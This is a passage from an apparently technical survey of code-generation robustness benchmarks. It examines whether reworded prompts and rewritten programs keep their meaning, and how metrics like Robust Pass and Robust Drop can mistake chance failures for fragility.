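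Neither inspection question covers whether the prompt still describes the same program. Chen and colleagues classed the "queer" variant as effective but unnatural, so they caught the change of meaning only because it also sounded wrong. A fluent rewording that altered the task could have passed inspection. The finished datasets probably preserve meaning better than this suggests, because the researchers tried to keep it when they repaired prompts. In this prompt, they restored "odd" and instead replaced "product" with "multiplication". But they don't report how often the reworded prompts kept their meaning.

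They tested six open models, from InCoder with 6 billion parameters to StarCoder with 15.5 billion, and generated 15 answers per prompt. Their abstract reports relative falls in pass@1 of 4.8% to 6.1% on average and up to 21.2%. All three figures come from one category of rewording, which turns an instruction into a question ("Can you write...?"). That change reduced the six models' average pass@1 from 31.8% to 30.3% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 44.2% on MBPP. InCoder had the largest fall, from 19.7% to 15.6% on MBPP.

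Across all 21 changes, the averages were 30.9% and 46.2%, relative drops of about 2.8% and 1.9%. These are far smaller than ReCode's drops, partly because Chen and colleagues average over the variants instead of counting the worst one. In the full results, the averages printed for synonym substitution, 18.3% and 27.7%, are misprints, since the six models' individual scores average about 31% and 46%.

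Phrasing an instruction as a polite question can still change whether a model solves a particular task. One MBPP task requires a function that checks whether a number's parity is odd. WizardCoder solved it when the prompt began with "Write" but swapped `True` and `False` when it began with "Can you write". Both prompts describe the same function, so this failure does look like fragility.

### Rewriting with a language model

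A large language model can usually tell which sense of "odd" a sentence uses, so newer projects use one to reword tasks. *SPARK* (Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) does this to improve code generation. It rephrases a task in several ways, collects candidate solutions for all the versions and chooses a solution from the group that agrees best on generated tests. Like a robustness benchmark, it assumes that the rewritten prompts still describe the original task.

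GPT-4o applied 14 kinds of change to produce 12,586 variants. Three of the co-authors, who had designed the changes, rated a random sample of 500 and judged 96.4% equivalent in meaning, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. They agreed with one another on 88.9% of the equivalence ratings.

Instructions turned into questions were rated equivalent least often, at 79.6%. In one published example, GPT-4o split a clear instruction into several questions, which let the answering model choose the details. The same change caused the largest falls in Chen and colleagues' experiment, although they had inspected and repaired their versions. A suite that includes this change without such an inspection may measure lost requirements as well as sensitivity to tone.

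The ratings for function names depend on whether a name counts as part of the request. The co-authors judged every sampled variant with an unrelated or misleading name to be equivalent, including one that renames `multinomial_sampling` to `chocolate_cheesecake`. This makes sense if a name is only a label, and Taherkhani and colleagues do correct function names before running the tests. But a name can also specify the task. In another of their examples, GPT-4o changed `left_jacobian` to `right_jacobian`, and the paper presents the resulting code as more numerically stable. The example seems to come from the mathematics of rotations, where the left and right Jacobians are different matrices, so a programmer who followed the new name could write a correct function for it and fail the tests.

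### Letting a model judge the meaning

In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite 100 LeetCode-style programming puzzles in seven ways, which gave 700 variants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared each variant with its original, using a rubric that covered whether the task, the input and output formats, the reasoning needed and all critical information were intact, and that included an overall score. A score of 10 means purely cosmetic changes, 4 to 5 means "major logical shifts" and 1 to 3 means an altered core task.

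| Rewrite | Average preservation score |
|---|---|
| Told as a story | 8.89 |
| Told as a game | 8.01 |
| Moved to another domain, such as salaries for numbers | 7.07 |
| Examples made confusing | 6.71 |
| Irrelevant constraints added | 3.82 |
| Objective mildly negated | 2.56 |
| Objective reversed | 1.83 |

The judge can evidently recognise a reversed task, but Roh and colleagues used its scores to plot accuracy against preservation, not to reject variants. They kept the added constraints in their main results and described them as logically inert, despite their score of 3.82.

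Their own example shows why the judge may have been right. One possible addition to the prompt says that the input is a palindrome. A program could then read half of the input, infer the rest, and do exactly what the new prompt asks, but it would fail the original tests, which contain other inputs. This variant is invalid under the one-directional condition above because it permits programs that the original task does not.

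Added constraints can also help a model solve a problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 11 problems only in the version with extra constraints, and Roh and colleagues suggest that the additions may have made unstated assumptions explicit. If so, the variants contained information that the originals lacked, and the two scores are for different tasks.

Another problem is that the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also one of the nine models under evaluation. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 47.9% when the problems had extra constraints, and if it misreads a variant when solving it, it may also misread it when judging it. Roh and colleagues used a model instead of human raters to avoid fatigue and subjectivity, but this leaves the judge's error rate unknown.

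The two kinds of negation were not meant to preserve the task, and they show what happens when a benchmark scores invalid variants as if they were valid. In one problem, the program must sum the squares of the elements whose positions divide the length of the list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, that is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. The negated version uses the positions that do not divide the length, which leaves only the third, so the answer is 9. Llama 3.1 returned 9 and failed because the expected output was still 21. DeepSeek-14B solved the original problem instead and passed.

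Roh and colleagues found that tests throughout the reversed problems were outdated, and they say that the accuracies don't reflect real ability, but they still conclude that models can't invert an objective. One problem originally asked for the number of passengers over 60. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all correctly counted those aged 60 or less in the reversed version, but all three failed because the test still expected the original count.

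Tran (2026), in *perturber*, uses a second measurement to help interpret a model judge's verdicts. The perturber service, built at IBM Research, applies 68 small changes to any text and isn't specific to code. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether the texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning, three times per pair. Tran also calculated each pair's normalized edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. A verdict of "same" is more informative when the wording has changed a lot than when the two texts are nearly identical.

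This works only if the second measurement doesn't repeat the first. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, while edit distance was more independent, at −0.37. On average, the judge found the same meaning in 67% of cases for changes that the catalogue classes as natural and meaning-preserving, and in 15% for changes that deliberately alter the content. Some of the lower rates don't point to a real problem. For example, the judge treated an added note of urgency as a different message. The check also exposed two defects in the software that makes the changes.

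Edit distance doesn't help with the opposite error, a tiny edit that reverses the meaning. Deleting "not" from a long docstring barely changes the distance, so only the judge can catch it, and judges make mistakes. In one published pair, "What is the capital of France" became a question that starts "Why did the capital of France", and the judge labeled the two "same". The printed text breaks off there, so the rest may soften the change, but a "why" question normally needs a different answer from a "what" question. The test used only six source texts, enough to show that the method runs but too few to rate individual changes for use on programming tasks.

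### Two ReCode variants, read closely

Wang and colleagues show variants of an MBPP task that asks for all "words which are at least 4 characters long in a string". Synonym substitution changed this to "words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

"Equal" conflicts with "at least", so a reader could take the request to mean words of exactly four letters. "Chain" is worse, because it isn't a Python type and could suggest a linked series of items. ReCode's filter protects words that also occur as names in the code, but Python's name for the text type is `str`, so "string" can still be replaced.

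A careful reader might still recover the task. The function is called `find_char_long`, and the examples in ReCode's MBPP prompts show the expected results, so a five-letter word among them would rule out "exactly four". The prompt's description and examples would then conflict, and a model that followed the description would fail. It isn't obvious that robustness should mean following a clear example over a broken sentence.

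Translation to German and back gave a much more fluent version, "find all words in a string at least 4 characters long", but put the length condition next to "string" instead of "words". Read strictly, this could mean every word in any string of four or more characters, including two-letter words. Few people would read it that way, and an annotator who had just seen the original would almost certainly choose "exactly preserved". The average embedding score for back-translated MBPP docstrings is 0.95. Every check described so far might miss the same shift in a less familiar task.

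A more direct check would be to give the variant to a programmer who hasn't seen the original, then run their program on the original tests. None of these projects reports doing this. A strong language model could replace the programmer at much lower cost, but only to flag variants for a person to read. Automatically deleting every variant the model fails would also remove valid ones that expose fragility.

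### How a few invalid variants add up

Small error rates matter more when a benchmark counts a task as solved only if the model solves every variant. As an illustration, not an estimate for any real suite, suppose that 10% of variants are invalid and that each one is invalid independently of the others. With five variants per task, the share of tasks with at least one invalid variant is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 = 1 - 0.59 = 0.41$$

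A model that followed every prompt exactly could then solve as few as 59% of the tasks on all five variants, even while passing 90% of the individual variants. A model that ignored the changed wording, as DeepSeek-14B did, could score 100%.

The same calculation for other error rates, and for the 38 docstring variants that ReCode makes of each task, gives:

| Invalid variants | Tasks affected, 5 variants each | Tasks affected, 38 variants each |
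|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 3.6% (the non-equivalent share in SPARK's sample) | 17% | 75% |
| 10% | 41% | 98% |

Invalid variants probably cluster in certain tasks rather than occurring independently, because a task containing a word like "odd" is at risk every time a program looks for synonyms. If each task has five variants and 10% of all variants are invalid, the share of tasks with at least one invalid variant could be anywhere from 10%, if the errors all fall on the same tasks, to 50%, if no two errors share a task. ReCode's human ratings don't provide the missing error rate either, because the 10% of pairs without a majority for "exactly preserved" include slight changes that no test would detect.

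If a suite has five variants per task and errors are independent, keeping the share of affected tasks to no more than about 5% requires an error rate of 1% or less. Showing that with 95% confidence requires checking about 300 randomly chosen variants and finding no invalid ones.

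## Rewriting code and checking that it still behaves the same

Unlike a reworded request, a rewritten program can be run and compared with the original. If the two versions return different results for the same input, the rewrite has changed the program's behavior, and no human raters are needed to confirm it. Showing that a rewrite has not changed the behavior is much harder, and the checks that benchmark builders use for this vary widely in rigor.

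### What counts as the same behaviour

Two programs are observationally equivalent if nobody could tell them apart by running them. For code transformations, *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) requires that, on every possible input, both programs return the same value or raise the same exception and have the same externally visible effects, such as printed output or changed files. If one program halts on an input, the other must too.

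This definition ignores speed and memory use. It also leaves open which inputs are possible, and whether two versions behave the same can depend on that. One of ReCode's variants renames the parameter `s` of `remove_Occ` to `lines`. The call `remove_Occ("hello", "l")` works as before, but `remove_Occ(s="hello", ch="l")` now raises an error. The renaming is harmless if the tests use only positional arguments, but in a library it would break the code of users who pass arguments by name.

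No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. For any program and input, one function can run the program on that input, discard any output and return 0, while a second function returns 0 immediately. The two functions are equivalent exactly when the program halts on that input. People can still prove that a particular pair of programs is equivalent, or that a particular kind of rewrite always preserves behavior.

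### Three rewrites that look safe

ReCode and many other suites turn `for` loops into `while` loops. The loop on the left adds up the numbers in `a` that aren't negative, with `t` starting at 0. The loop on the right is the obvious `while` version.

```python
# original                     # rewritten
for i in range(len(a)):        i = 0
    if a[i] < 0:               while i < len(a):
        continue                   if a[i] < 0:
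    t = t + a[i]                       continue
                                   t = t + a[i]
                                   i = i + 1
```

`continue` jumps back to the top of the loop. A `for` loop then moves on to the next index by itself, but in the `while` loop the jump skips `i = i + 1`, so `i` stops changing at the first negative number and the program runs forever.

The next loop moves every item from the list `q` to the list `out`:

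```python
# original                     # rewritten
for i in range(len(q)):        i = 0
    out.append(q.pop())        while i < len(q):
                                   out.append(q.pop())
                                   i = i + 1
```

`range(len(q))` fixes the number of passes before the loop starts. The `while` loop compares `i` with the current length of the list, which shrinks as `i` grows, so it stops about halfway. But `for x in q` also checks the current length on every pass, so a rule that is wrong for one form of `for` loop can be right for another.

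The third rewrite swaps the two sides of an operator. The condition `i != len(a) and a[i] == x` checks whether the list has an item at position `i` and, if so, whether it equals `x`. Python evaluates the left side first and skips the right side if the left is false, so it never reads past the end of the list. After the swap, the condition is `a[i] == x and i != len(a)`, so Python reads `a[i]` before checking that it exists.

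| Rewrite | Same result | Different result | Original gives | Rewrite gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with `continue` | `a = [3, 4]` | `a = [3, -1, 4]` | 7 | never finishes |
| Loop that shortens its list | `q = [1]` | `q = [1, 2, 3, 4]` | `[4, 3, 2, 1]` | `[4, 3]` |
| Swapped `and` | `a = [5]`, `x = 5`, `i = 0` | `a = [5]`, `x = 5`, `i = 1` | `False` | `IndexError` |

Swapping the sides of the two comparisons instead would give `len(a) != i and x == a[i]`, which is safe. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) limits its swap to comparisons that are symmetric or reversible. Wang and colleagues describe ReCode's swap as acting on a "binary logical operation", which could include `and`, although their example is a comparison. Swapping the sides of a comparison can also change the result. For example, `s.pop() < s.pop()` becomes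 `s.pop() > s.pop()`, which removes the same two items in the same order but tests whether the first is greater than the second, rather than less.

The ReCode paper prints two versions of its `for`/`while` example. In the main text, the loop for `remove_Occ` ends with `i = i + 1`. The version in the appendix, which opens with `while i in list(range(len(s))):`, never increases `i`. When removing the letter l from "hello", that loop would check the h forever. It would still reach `break` in the prompt's other two examples, because the first character is the one to remove. This may be only a slip in the figure. The prompt also ends right after `break`, with the body of the loop still open, so a model could add the missing line before going on. CodeGen-16B-mono lost few of its successes after the switch from `for` to `while`, so missing increments can't have ruined many prompts for that model.

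The two forms share the name "for/while switch" but require different continuations. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), which studied tools that detect programs with the same function, found that different ways of implementing the same family of rewrites can expose different errors, even when the locations and number of edits are the same. A list of transformation names is therefore not enough to reproduce a suite.

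### Similarity scores

The weakest check in use measures how similar the original and rewritten code look. CodeBLEU, a standard score for this, compares wording, syntax trees and data flow (which values depend on which variables). Wang and colleagues calculated the syntax and data-flow parts for ReCode's code changes, got averages of 0.96 and 0.97, and took these as a sign of good quality.

The syntax and data-flow scores are not evidence that a rewrite behaves the same as the original. In ReCode's opening example, InCoder wrote `!=` where `==` was correct. That reverses the function's result, but the syntax tree keeps its shape and the same values flow to the same places, so a rewrite with this mistake would score almost perfectly. Changes that don't affect what the function returns can also score low. On MBPP, inserting dead code scores 0.72 for syntax and 0.67 for data flow, and turning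 the docstring into comments scores 0.76 for syntax. Wang and colleagues expected low scores for these changes and call the measure imperfect. It is a reasonable measure of how much a transformation visibly changes the code.

### Inspection, and the 23 transformations that failed it

A person who reads both versions can notice a skipped increment or an unsafe swap. Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) relied mainly on this check in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, a study of tools that revise Java methods in response to review comments. They designed nine kinds of rewrite, inspected more than 100 methods with their variants, compiled the results and concluded that behaviour was unchanged. Their software also builds every variant with a parser that rejects malformed code, but the parser can't detect well-formed code that behaves differently from the original.

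Two of the nine rules can change a program's behaviour if the software implements them as the paper words them. One adds a second variable with the same initial value as an existing one and makes all later code use the new variable. If the original line is `String line = reader.readLine();`, repeating the call makes the program read two lines from the file and use the second. The other rule swaps neighbouring assignments as long as the second doesn't depend on a variable set in the first. This allows `a = b; b = 0;` to become `b = 0; a = b;`, which sets `a` to 0 instead of the original value of `b`. The software may have safeguards that the description omits, and such cases may be rare in the dataset. But the inspection covered only about a dozen methods for each kind of rewrite, and these could easily include no line that reads from a file.

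The largest published inspection had a bad result. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) wanted to reuse existing transformations to improve tools that detect vulnerable code. They found 94 transformations in 28 publications. Renaming variables was by far the most common, used in 25 of the 28. Nineteen publications shared their code. Hort and colleagues kept those whose code worked on C or C++ and offered more than one transformation, which left four repositories: NatGen, CodeImitator, RoPGen and LimitsOfML4Vuln. These supplied 39 transformations that could run on the study's dataset, Devign, which contains 27,318 functions from open-source projects.

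For each of the 39 transformations, they read up to 20 transformed functions and rejected the transformation if they found one that behaved differently from the original. They rejected 23 transformations.

The paper describes a few of the problems. One transformation moved the definition of a loop variable into the header of a `for` loop. In C, a variable defined there exists only inside that loop, so a second loop that used the same variable referred to an undefined variable. RoPGen's renaming didn't account for functions that contain assembly code. Other transformations needed a whole file, with imports and a main function, but the dataset contains only single functions. Hort and colleagues attribute much of this to edge cases that the original researchers didn't encounter because they worked on other data.

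One bad function was enough to reject a transformation, so the 23 rejections don't mean that 59% of rewritten functions were wrong. The 16 transformations that passed aren't necessarily safe either, because one that corrupts 5% of functions would pass a check of 20 random ones about 36% of the time. Hort and colleagues say that more extensive checks might find further faults.

Some of the 23 rejections may also come from a difference in definitions. LimitsOfML4Vuln comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023), which defines a transformation as semantic preserving if it doesn't affect whether the code contains a vulnerability. The paper's list of such transformations includes reordering a function's parameters. This can leave a buffer overflow in place, but any existing call to the function then passes its arguments in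 the wrong order, so the transformation meets the paper's definition but not the one based on behaviour.

### What this means for ReCode

Sixteen of the 39 transformations passed, but every one from NatGen failed. Four of ReCode's six syntax changes come from NatGen. *SemRep* (2026), a method for training models on transformed code, still follows ReCode in taking its syntax perturbations from NatGen.

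Hort and colleagues put their individual verdicts in an online appendix, and the paper itself doesn't describe what went wrong with each NatGen transformation. Their result also doesn't necessarily apply to ReCode. They tested NatGen on C and C++ functions from large projects, while ReCode applies it to short, self-contained Python functions. The loop-variable error can't happen in Python, because a loop variable still exists after the loop ends, and the benchmark functions contain no assembly code.

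Some rewrites cause problems specific to Python, though. Rewriting `a += b` as `a = a + b` is harmless for ordinary integers in Java. If `a` is a Python list, the first form changes the existing list and the second creates a new one, so the change no longer reaches other variables that refer to the old list. Adding code that never runs can also change behavior. Placing `yield` under `if False:` turns an ordinary Python function into a generator, so calling it returns an iterator instead of the function's result. ReCode should avoid this because it copies its dead statements from the surrounding code, but its published example still has a `break` outside a loop. The failures in C are a good reason to check NatGen's Python output properly, but we can't tell from them what the check would find.

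The transformations were originally made for training models. *NatGen* (2022) describes them as turning natural, human-written code into an artificial form so that a model can learn to turn it back, yet ReCode presents some of them as natural. An occasional faulty example probably does little harm in a large training set, but in a benchmark that requires success on every variant, a single faulty one can make a model fail the whole task.

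Hort and colleagues then tested two vulnerability-detection models, VulBERTa and PLBART, on code rewritten with the 16 surviving transformations, and the predicted label changed in 49% of cases. Averaging VulBERTa's predictions over several variants of a function lowered its accuracy from 64.71% to 52.49%, although they had hoped that combining a model's predictions would make it more accurate. Always answering "not vulnerable" would do roughly as well, since about 54% of the functions in the dataset aren't vulnerable.

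Risse and Böhme had tested the same two models and four others on functions from the same dataset. Their transformations lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points on average. Some gap is expected because the two experiments used different transformations and summarised the results differently. But the transformations in Hort and colleagues' study that applied to every function changed only white space, comments and dead code, and Risse andBöhme's list includes those changes too. The gap is wide enough that it would be worth checking whether the inputs also differed in some unintended way, such as how the software prints the code back out.

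### Running both versions

Differential testing runs two versions of a program and compares the results, so the check doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, used it on Java programs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with test suites. They applied transformations designed to preserve behaviour, discarded variants with conflicting names, and then ran each project's tests. A variant had to pass and fail the same tests as the original, rather than pass them all, because the original programs contain bugs. The agent benchmark whose definition opens this section also uses matching test results as its working standard.

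If a reliable test gives different results for the two versions, they behave differently, but matching results show only that they agree on the inputs tried. One of Le-Cong and colleagues' transformations swaps the two sides of a string comparison, so that `a.equals(b)` becomes `b.equals(a)`. If `b` is null, the original returns `false` and the variant throws an exception. The tests would catch this only if one of them ran that line with `b` set to null. In C, reading one item past the end of an array, as the swapped `and` does, often causes no visible error.

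The tests that come with a coding benchmark are weak evidence that a rewrite behaves the same as the original. MBPP has three per task. If a rewrite gives a wrong result on 1% of inputs, three random inputs would expose it about 3% of the time, and 300 about 95%. More inputs are easy to add because the original program supplies the right answers. A benchmark builder can generate thousands, include edge cases such as empty lists and repeated values, and compare the return values, exceptions, printed output and any changes to the arguments. Halting is the one part of the definition that testing can't settle. A time limit can show that a variant is much slower than the original, but not that it would never finish.

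### Proving a rule instead of checking its output

A proof covers every input, and it is often feasible for a restricted rewrite. The usual method is to prove the rule once, under stated conditions, and then have a program check those conditions each time the rule is applied. Turning `for i in range(len(a))` into `while i < len(a)` is safe if the loop has no `continue` of its own, its body changes neither `i` nor the length of `a`, and no later code reads `i`. The last condition is easy to forget, but it is needed because, after a list of five items, the `for` loop leaves `i` at 4 and the `while` loop leaves it at 5.

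Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so a checker that never accepts a bad rewrite must reject some good ones. For example, the rule above would reject the rewrite of the loop in `remove_Occ` because the loop shortens the string it iterates over. The rewrite is safe, however, since the loop exits immediately after shortening the string. Such rejections reduce the number of variants and skew them towards simple loops.

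A builder could avoid most of the conditions with a more literal translation, in which the `while` loop calls `next()` on an iterator and stops when it raises `StopIteration`. This handles `continue` and shrinking lists correctly, but hardly any programmer would write a loop this way.

Hort and colleagues propose a shared library of transformations that have been proven correct. Wang and colleagues don't report proving that ReCode's code changes are correct, or running the original and perturbed code on the same tests.

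### Half a function has no behaviour to preserve

Such a run would not have been straightforward, because ReCode's code changes apply to partial code. A half-written `remove_Occ` never returns a string, so there is no finished behaviour to compare. A benchmark builder can instead ask how the change affects the possible continuations.

A strict standard would require any continuation to have the same effect after the variant as after the original. Adding blank lines or well-formed dead code meets this standard, but context-sensitive changes such as renaming don't. The `for`/`while` switch also fails if the continuation reads `i`. Yet dead code lowers model performance by far the most of ReCode's syntax changes, while renaming with CodeBERT lowers it little. On partial code, then, how much a change lowers performance has little to do with how well it preserves meaning.

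A better explanation is that a language model continues a text with whatever is likely to come next, and an edit at the end of the prompt changes what is likely. After a `return` statement, the end of the function is a common continuation, even if the `return` is in a loop that runs zero times. Indentation makes this worse in Python, because if the prompt ends inside a dead block and the model writes the correct next line at the same depth, that line never runs either.

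A blank line at the cut gives a cleaner test of this explanation, because ReCode also inserts one between the docstring and the code. Both changes add a single empty line, and both have only one version per task, so they give a model the same number of chances to fail. These are the average Robust Drops over the nine models, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results for each model:

| Position of the blank line | HumanEval | MBPP |
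|---|---|---|
| Between the docstring and the code | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| After the code, where the model must continue | 10.7% | 20.2% |

The same edit does roughly three to four times as much damage at the cut. Programmers often leave a blank line after finishing a block, so the model may continue as if the current branch were complete. The effect may also depend on how the model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, groups line breaks with the indentation after them.

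This sensitivity is worth measuring because people who use code completion press Enter before waiting for a suggestion. But it concerns how the model infers its position in the function, so a large drop isn't evidence that the model has failed to recognise two equivalent programs.

For partial code, the builder can run a modest validity check by attaching the second half of the reference solution to each variant, applying any renaming there too, and running the tests. A pass shows that at least one correct continuation exists. Under current versions of Python, this check would have caught the misplaced `break`. It would also have caught the `while` loop without an increment, although a model could still have completed that prompt correctly.

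### Would a programmer write it?

A rewrite can preserve a program's behaviour and still produce code that developers would be unlikely to write. Le-Cong and colleagues measured how often this happens. They first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom weren't sure what "natural" meant for a code change. Based on the interviews, they defined a change as unnatural if it either makes the original code less readable or breaks its coding conventions. Ten developers then judged 1,098 changes to 220 buggy Java programs, with five developers judging each change. The changes came from 18 kinds of transformation.

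At least four of the five developers had to agree before a change counted as natural or unnatural. Le-Cong and colleagues report that 58.8% were natural and 19.3% unnatural, with the rest in dispute. (The counts they print, 641 and 214, work out at 58.4% and 19.5%.) The kind of change made a large difference. These shares follow from the printed counts:

| Level of the change | Changes judged | Natural | Unnatural | Disputed |
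|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 854 | 61.0% | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Expressions, such as swapped operands | 140 | 67.1% | 7.1% | 25.7% |
| Statements, such as rewritten loops and branches | 104 | 25.0% | 65.4% | 9.6% |

The overall figure therefore mostly reflects renaming, which made up more than three-quarters of the sample. A suite with more structural rewrites would do worse. Renaming sometimes failed as well, even with CodeBERT, which ReCode also uses because it tends to give more natural names. In one program, CodeBERT changed `v` to `V`, which breaks Java's naming convention.

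Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, close to the 0.36 for ReCode's naturalness ratings. The criteria are also open to question, because they measure whether a change makes the code worse. For a robustness benchmark, it matters more whether programmers write code like the result, and they write plenty of code that is hard to read. For example, replacing a clear name with its first letter makes code less readable, but one-letter names are common.

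To see how much unnatural changes distort a robustness score, Le-Cong and colleagues ran seven program-repair tools on the original and transformed bugs. They counted a case as unrobust if the tool's patch got better or worse. Natural changes caused 52.4% of these cases, a little less than their share of the sample. Removing the unnatural and disputed changes would therefore lower the measured fragility, but with natural changes alone, the outcome still changed for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the tool. The larger loss would be in coverage, because statement-level changes had applied to 71 of the 220 bugs, and only 18 of those had one that the developers judged natural.

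The ratings took about 60 hours and cost around 800 US dollars, so Le-Cong and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute. They considered cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of code. Risse and Böhme had used it to argue that their own transformations keep code natural. Le-Cong and colleagues found that a transformed program's score depends heavily on how natural the original was, so they measured the relative change in cross-entropy from the original program to the transformed one. This measure ranks a natural transformation above an unnatural one about 70% of the time.

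Even a more accurate version would have to be used carefully in a robustness benchmark, because it discards the variants to which one language model assigns the lowest probability, and other language models may well fail on those variants.

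## Scoring robustness without mistaking chance for fragility

A benchmark has to combine a model's results on several variants of each task into one score. ReCode counts the worst result, so even if every variant is valid, the score depends on how many variants the suite has and, for any system whose answers differ from run to run, on luck.

### ReCode's three metrics

For a nominal prompt $x$ and a random transformation, ReCode creates $s$ variants, $x_1$ to $x_s$. The model writes $n$ answers to each variant, and $f_i(x_j)$ is its $i$-th answer to variant $j$. Set $i$ consists of the $i$-th answer to every variant and succeeds only if all $s$ answers in it pass the tests. Wang and colleagues count the successful sets for each task, here called $r_x$, and use this count in the pass@k formula in place of the number of correct answers. Averaging over all $N$ tasks gives Robust Pass:

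$$\text{RP}_s@k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\binom{n-r_x}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The sum runs over the tasks, and $k$ is the number of sets drawn from the $n$. With one answer per prompt ($n = k = 1$), Robust Pass is simply the share of tasks that the model solves on every variant. Robust Drop expresses the fall from the nominal score as a fraction of that score:

$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass}@k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass}@k}$$

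Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. With one answer per prompt, it is

$$\text{RR}_s@1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N}$$

where $RC_s^{[-]}$ is the number of tasks that the model solves from the nominal prompt but fails on at least one variant, and $RC_s^{[+]}$ is the number that it fails from the nominal prompt but solves on at least one variant. With several samples per prompt, Wang and colleagues apply the pass@k formula to losses and gains separately and add the results.

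Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks from the nominal prompts. It fails 15 of these on at least one variant and solves 8 of the other 40 on at least one variant. Robust Pass is 45/100 = 45%, Robust Drop is 15/60 = 25%, and Robust Relative is (15 + 8)/100 = 23%.

Robust Pass is 45% only if the model fails each of the eight gained tasks on at least one variant. Robust Pass doesn't depend on the nominal result, so a gained task that the model solves on every variant counts towards it. If the model solved all eight on every variant, Robust Pass would be 53% and Robust Drop 12%, while Robust Relative would stay at 23%. Gained tasks that count in this way are also why some of ReCode's drops are negative.

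For $k$ above 1, Robust Pass requires every variant to succeed within a single set, so a success on variant 1 in one set can't combine with a success on variant 2 in another. If each answer is correct 90% of the time, Robust Pass with five variants and $k = 2$ is about 83%. A user who could try twice on each variant would get at least one correct answer for all five about 95% of the time.

### Three metrics, three winners

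On HumanEval docstrings, each metric puts a different model first:

| Model | Tasks solved, nominal prompt | Robust Pass (higher is better) | Robust Drop (lower is better) | Robust Relative (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 50 of 164 | 0.128 | 58.00% | 35.37% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 38 of 164 | 0.122 | 47.37% | 20.73% |
| GPT-J | 20 of 164 | 0.037 | 70.00% | 10.98% |

CodeGen-16B-mono has the highest Robust Pass of the nine models but also the worst Robust Relative. GPT-J has the best Robust Relative, largely because it solves so few tasks. It could lose at most 20 tasks, and the printed rates imply that it lost at least 14 of them, which few people would call robust.

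The rates also imply that up to half of the 58 changes for CodeGen-16B-mono were gains, tasks it solved only after ReCode altered the docstring. Wang and colleagues say such gains can "(arguably)" count as non-robust behaviour. These gains matter to someone who wants to know whether wording affects the answer at all, but they don't harm a user who wants working programs.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three metrics, because a high Robust Pass doesn't guarantee a low Robust Drop or Robust Relative. They also found that Robust Drop stays stable as $k$ grows, while Robust Relative rises, since more samples give each task's result more chances to change. Robust Relative figures are therefore comparable only at the same $k$.

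### More variants, lower scores

Adding a variant to an existing set can lower Robust Pass but never raise it. The number of variants is therefore part of the score's definition, and ReCode uses more than the $s = 5$ in the metric's name suggests. Each task has 38 docstring variants, five from each of seven random transformations and one from each of three fixed ones. A few may be identical, for example when a 5% typo rate leaves a short sentence unchanged.

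A suite with five paraphrases per task and one with 38 docstring variants can't be compared on Robust Pass directly. If a model has one result for each of $v$ variants of a task and passes $c$ of them, the chance that a random subset of $m$ variants contains only passes is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{m}}{\binom{v}{m}}$$

A model that passes 18 of a task's 20 variants scores 0 if it must pass all 20, but averages 0.55 if it must pass every variant in a random subset of five. Averaging the subset score over tasks gives both suites a score at the same number of variants, $m$, although the suites may still contain different kinds of change.

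### What chance does on its own

Suppose a model solves every task 90% of the time, regardless of wording. If it writes one answer to each of five variants, it gets all five right with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$. Its pass@1 is 0.90, so its Robust Drop is 34%, even though it isn't sensitive to wording.

The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Success rate on every prompt | Robust Pass, 5 variants | Robust Drop, 5 variants | Robust Relative, 5 variants | Robust Pass, 38 variants |
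|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 6% | 68% |
| 90% | 59% | 34% | 47% | 2% |
| 70% | 17% | 76% | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | 94% | 97% | under 0.1% |

Robust Drop can penalize chance failures because it compares one attempt at the nominal prompt with five attempts at the variants. Generating more answers per prompt doesn't remove this penalty, because a larger $n$ only makes the estimate of 0.59 more precise. When Wang and colleagues sampled answers from CodeGen-16B-mono, using one version of each transformation, the Robust Drop for syntax changes was 61% with one answer per prompt and 55% with 100. The difference shows how noisy a single sample can be, but both figures may include a penalty for chance.

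Pass@1 alone isn't enough to calculate the penalty either. A model that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 0.90, but its Robust Drop is zero.

Real systems fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times under each of twelve configurations on the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified, without perturbing anything. They report pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for agentic coding, solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt, but its pass^5 was only 15.5%. In ReCode's terms, that is a Robust Drop of 55% with identical prompts. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the figures were 63.5% and 49.1%, a drop of 23%.

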